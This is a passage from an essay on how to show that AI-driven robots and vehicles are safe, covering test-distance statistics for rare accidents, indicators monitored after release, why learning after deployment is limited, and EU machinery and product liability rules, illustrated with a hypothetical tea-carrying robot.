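Testing the finished robot avoids many arguments about its parts, but rare accidents require a great deal of it. If a car has one collision every L kilometres on average, and collisions happen independently, the chance of driving D kilometres without one is e<sup>−D/L</sup>. For 95% confidence that the car is at least as good as the target, this chance has to be no more than 5%. That gives

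D = L × ln 20 ≈ 3L

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) uses a target of one collision per 3.85 million kilometres, which takes about 11.6 million collision-free kilometres to support. A single collision during the test would raise the requirement to about 18 million. Higher confidence also requires more driving. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) gives multipliers for the test distance from 2.99 to 9.21, the highest for 99.99% confidence.

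Deaths are rarer than collisions, so comparing death rates takes even more driving. *Certified Control* (2021) estimates that it would take 275 million miles to establish with 95% confidence that a car has a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. According to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust* (2025), Waymo's robotaxis had driven roughly 100 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer injuries and airbag deployments than human drivers would have had. This is substantial evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, since human drivers would have caused only about one death over the same distance.

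The same contrast applies to the tea robot. Supporting a limit of one scald in 5,000 trips takes about 15,000 trips without a scald, which a thousand robots making ten trips a day would complete in a day and a half. Supporting a limit of one death per 100,000 robot-years takes about 300,000 robot-years without a death, which would take the same thousand robots three centuries.

Aircraft makers face an even stricter target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which Bloomfield and Rushby calculate would take around 115,000 years to demonstrate by testing alone. Makers instead examine the design and construction until they have strong reasons to believe the aircraft has no serious faults, and then test it to add to this confidence. Without such reasons, n hours of testing without a failure give only about even odds of another n hours without one. If engineers are already 95% confident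 that the design has no faults, the same test makes another 10n hours without a failure likely. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to claim that confidence, but engineers can reach it for a short program that limits the robot's speed.

### Watching the robot after release

A manufacturer can also learn from events that fall short of an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in a safety case still hold. Suppose the case assumes that a child comes within a metre of an open hot drink on one trip in 1,000, but the robots record it on one in 50. The manufacturer can then find out that the assumption is wrong before anybody gets burned. If only one robot records the higher rate, its camera may be dirty, but if they all do, the fault is probably in the design or the safety case. UL 4600, a standard for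 autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

However, a robot that fails to see the boy also fails to record that he came too close, so poor perception can make its indicator look better than it should. The manufacturer would also need an outside source, such as reports from families or recordings that people review, though many families would object to the recordings.

Collecting data is also different from letting the robot learn from it. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti note that standards don't recommend learning after deployment. One reason is that test results describe the system that was tested. *Certified Control* makes this point about ordinary software, where any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles driven before the change. By the same reasoning, a robot that retrained itself every night would invalidate its earlier test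 results each time.

The manufacturer can still use the data to retrain the model, then repeat the tests and release a new version. This is slower, and a robot might repeat a mistake for weeks while the family waits for the update. Some narrow adjustments could be safe in the meantime. For example, the robot could raise its estimate of how often the lid fails based on its own count, but would need the manufacturer's approval to lower it. It would then be more likely to refuse to carry tea when the lid is fine than to carry it in a cup with a bad lid.

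### Who must assess the risk, and who pays?

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, makes the manufacturer responsible for the risk assessment. The assessment must include hazards the manufacturer can foresee from a machine's "self-evolving behaviour", the regulation's term for behaviour that changes through learning. The manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions. A machine may not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while learning.

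If a safety function relies on self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, an officially approved independent organisation, called a notified body, has to take part in the assessment. The manufacturer can't declare compliance on its own. The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to be able to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. Some household appliances come under other EU rules, so the maker of a tea robot would first have to find out which rules apply.

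Standards fill in the technical detail. ISO 10218, updated in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Both begin with a risk assessment by people. In a factory, the company that installs a robot must also assess the finished installation, because a robot that is safe by itself can be dangerous when it holds a knife or stands next to a walkway. A family installs the tea robot without such an assessment, so the manufacturer has to anticipate the stairs and the boy.

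The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the product is technically complex.

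A court judging whether a product is defective considers the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared later if it came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict it.

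This narrows the liability gap that *Mind the Gaps* describes, but the boy's family wouldn't automatically win. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a burn alone doesn't prove that the robot lacked it. The manufacturer might argue that one scald in 5,000 trips is better than most human carers manage. The family might reply that nobody expects a robot to carry an open cup over a child. The robot's risk estimate wouldn't settle the dispute, but its records could help the family if they showed that it had calculated a high risk and set off anyway.
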